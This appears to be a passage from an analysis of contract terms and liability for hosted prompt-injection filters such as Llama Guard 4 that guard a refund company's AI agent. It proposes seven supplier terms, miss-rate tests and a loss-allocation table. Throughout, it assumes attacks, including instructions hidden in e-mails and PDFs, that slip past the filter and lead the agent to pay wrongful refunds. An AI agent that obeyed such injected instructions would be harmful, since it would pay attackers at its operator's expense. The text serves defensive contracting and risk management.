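Meta provides Llama Guard 4 "as is" and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses. The open-source licence of NeMo Guardrails has similar terms, which apply unless the law requires otherwise. These terms are normal for free software, and it would be strange to expect a supplier to cover the losses of users it doesn't know.

The refund company should also check that it has a licence to use Llama Guard 4. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 does not license the multimodal models to companies based in the EU. Llama Guard 4 classifies images as well as text, so this restriction appears to cover it.

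Paying for a service gives the customer only limited legal protection. AWS's standard customer agreement disclaims most warranties and generally limits compensation to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the refund company paid 50 euros a month for the filter, it could recover at most 600 euros, the value of 12 wrong refunds. A filter that misses one attack in ten could cost it 18,250 euros a year.

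Aviation suppliers accept much more responsibility. The support agreement that AC 20-148 requires gives the customer the information to prevent an accident, though it doesn't necessarily make the supplier pay for one. The refund company would probably gain more from such support than from a higher limit on compensation.

### Seven terms for the refund company

Here is a plain-language draft for the hosted filter, which a lawyer would have to adapt. "You" is the supplier and "we" is the refund company.

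1. You send a version label with every verdict. You give us 30 days' notice of a change and keep the old version running for 90 days after it. You may install an urgent fix sooner if you tell us the same day.
2. You state each version's detection and false alarm rates at a given cut-off, for each language and file format. An independent laboratory keeps the test set.
3. We may attack the service with our own test texts, and you may not train on them.
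4. If the service can't finish a check, it returns an error and never a harmless verdict.
5. If you learn of a kind of attack that the service regularly misses, you tell us within five working days, even if you have no fix. We do the same for you.
6. An independent assessor may inspect your test and change records once a year. You keep a copy in escrow, which we may consult if you close the service.
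7. If you break one of these terms, you pay for the wrong refunds that result, up to 73,000 euros a year. You don't pay for misses within the rate you stated.

The second term needs a margin for chance. If the supplier states a miss rate of 10% and the laboratory uses 400 attacks, the laboratory should expect about 40 misses. A filter with a true miss rate of 10% would miss more than 50 only about 4% of the time, so the contract could treat 51 or more misses as a breach. Without an agreed test set, the supplier could argue that the company's attacks were unusually difficult.

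The limit in the last term is the most that attackers could take in a year through automatic refunds from the redesigned agent. With the current design, they could take up to 1,825,000 euros a year, and few suppliers would accept that risk for a small monthly fee.

A small customer has little chance of getting AWS to sign this, though large suppliers accept stricter terms when the law requires them. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to include audit rights and exit arrangements in their contracts for important computing services. The refund company might have more success with a smaller supplier. For Prompt Guard 2, it could pay a specialist firm to test each version and provide support, much as third parties dedicate commercial parts for nuclear plants.

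If the company can negotiate only a few terms, it should probably start with the version label, the error returned on failure and the notice of known weaknesses. These terms cost the supplier little, and the company can act on them before it loses money.

### Who should bear the loss

There are good reasons to hold the integrator, here the refund company, responsible. It chose what its agent may do, and only it knows what a missed attack would cost. The same filter might protect a recipe chatbot, where a miss costs nothing. The company can also check orders or lower the refund limit to reduce its losses, which the supplier can't do. If the supplier paid for every wrong refund, the company would have less reason to take those precautions. Broad liability might also lead Meta to stop publishing guard models, which would hurt careful users too.

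The case for holding the supplier responsible is that it has information its customers lack. Only the supplier has the training data and the change history, and it may hear about weaknesses from many customers. If an update damages detection in Polish, one engineer at the supplier might find the problem in a day, while 200 customers running the same test would spend 200 days in total. Under standard terms, the supplier also loses little by keeping quiet about a known weakness and may lose sales by admitting it.

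If the supplier had to pay only for misses, it could reduce its payments by lowering the cut-off until the filter flagged a quarter of all e-mails, and the refund company's staff would have to deal with the false alarms. A fair contract therefore has to cover both error rates.

It seems most reasonable to divide responsibility by what each company controls. The supplier would answer for the accuracy of its statements, for its updates and for telling customers about known weaknesses. The integrator would answer for how it uses the component and for misses within the supplier's stated rate.

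| What happened | Who should pay |
|---|---|
| The filter misses 8% of attacks, and the supplier had stated 10% | Refund company |
| An unannounced update raises the miss rate from 10% to 30% | Supplier, for the extra misses |
| The company uses a cut-off for which the supplier gave no figures | Refund company |
| The supplier knew that the filter missed instructions in PDFs and told nobody | Supplier |
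| The filter returns an error, and the agent pays anyway | Refund company |
| The filter returns "harmless" for a file it could not open | Supplier, if it had promised an error |

In the second case, the extra misses come to two a day, or about 3,000 euros a month with the 50-euro limit. The company could claim that money only if it could show when the update happened, so it needs the version label as evidence as well as for testing.
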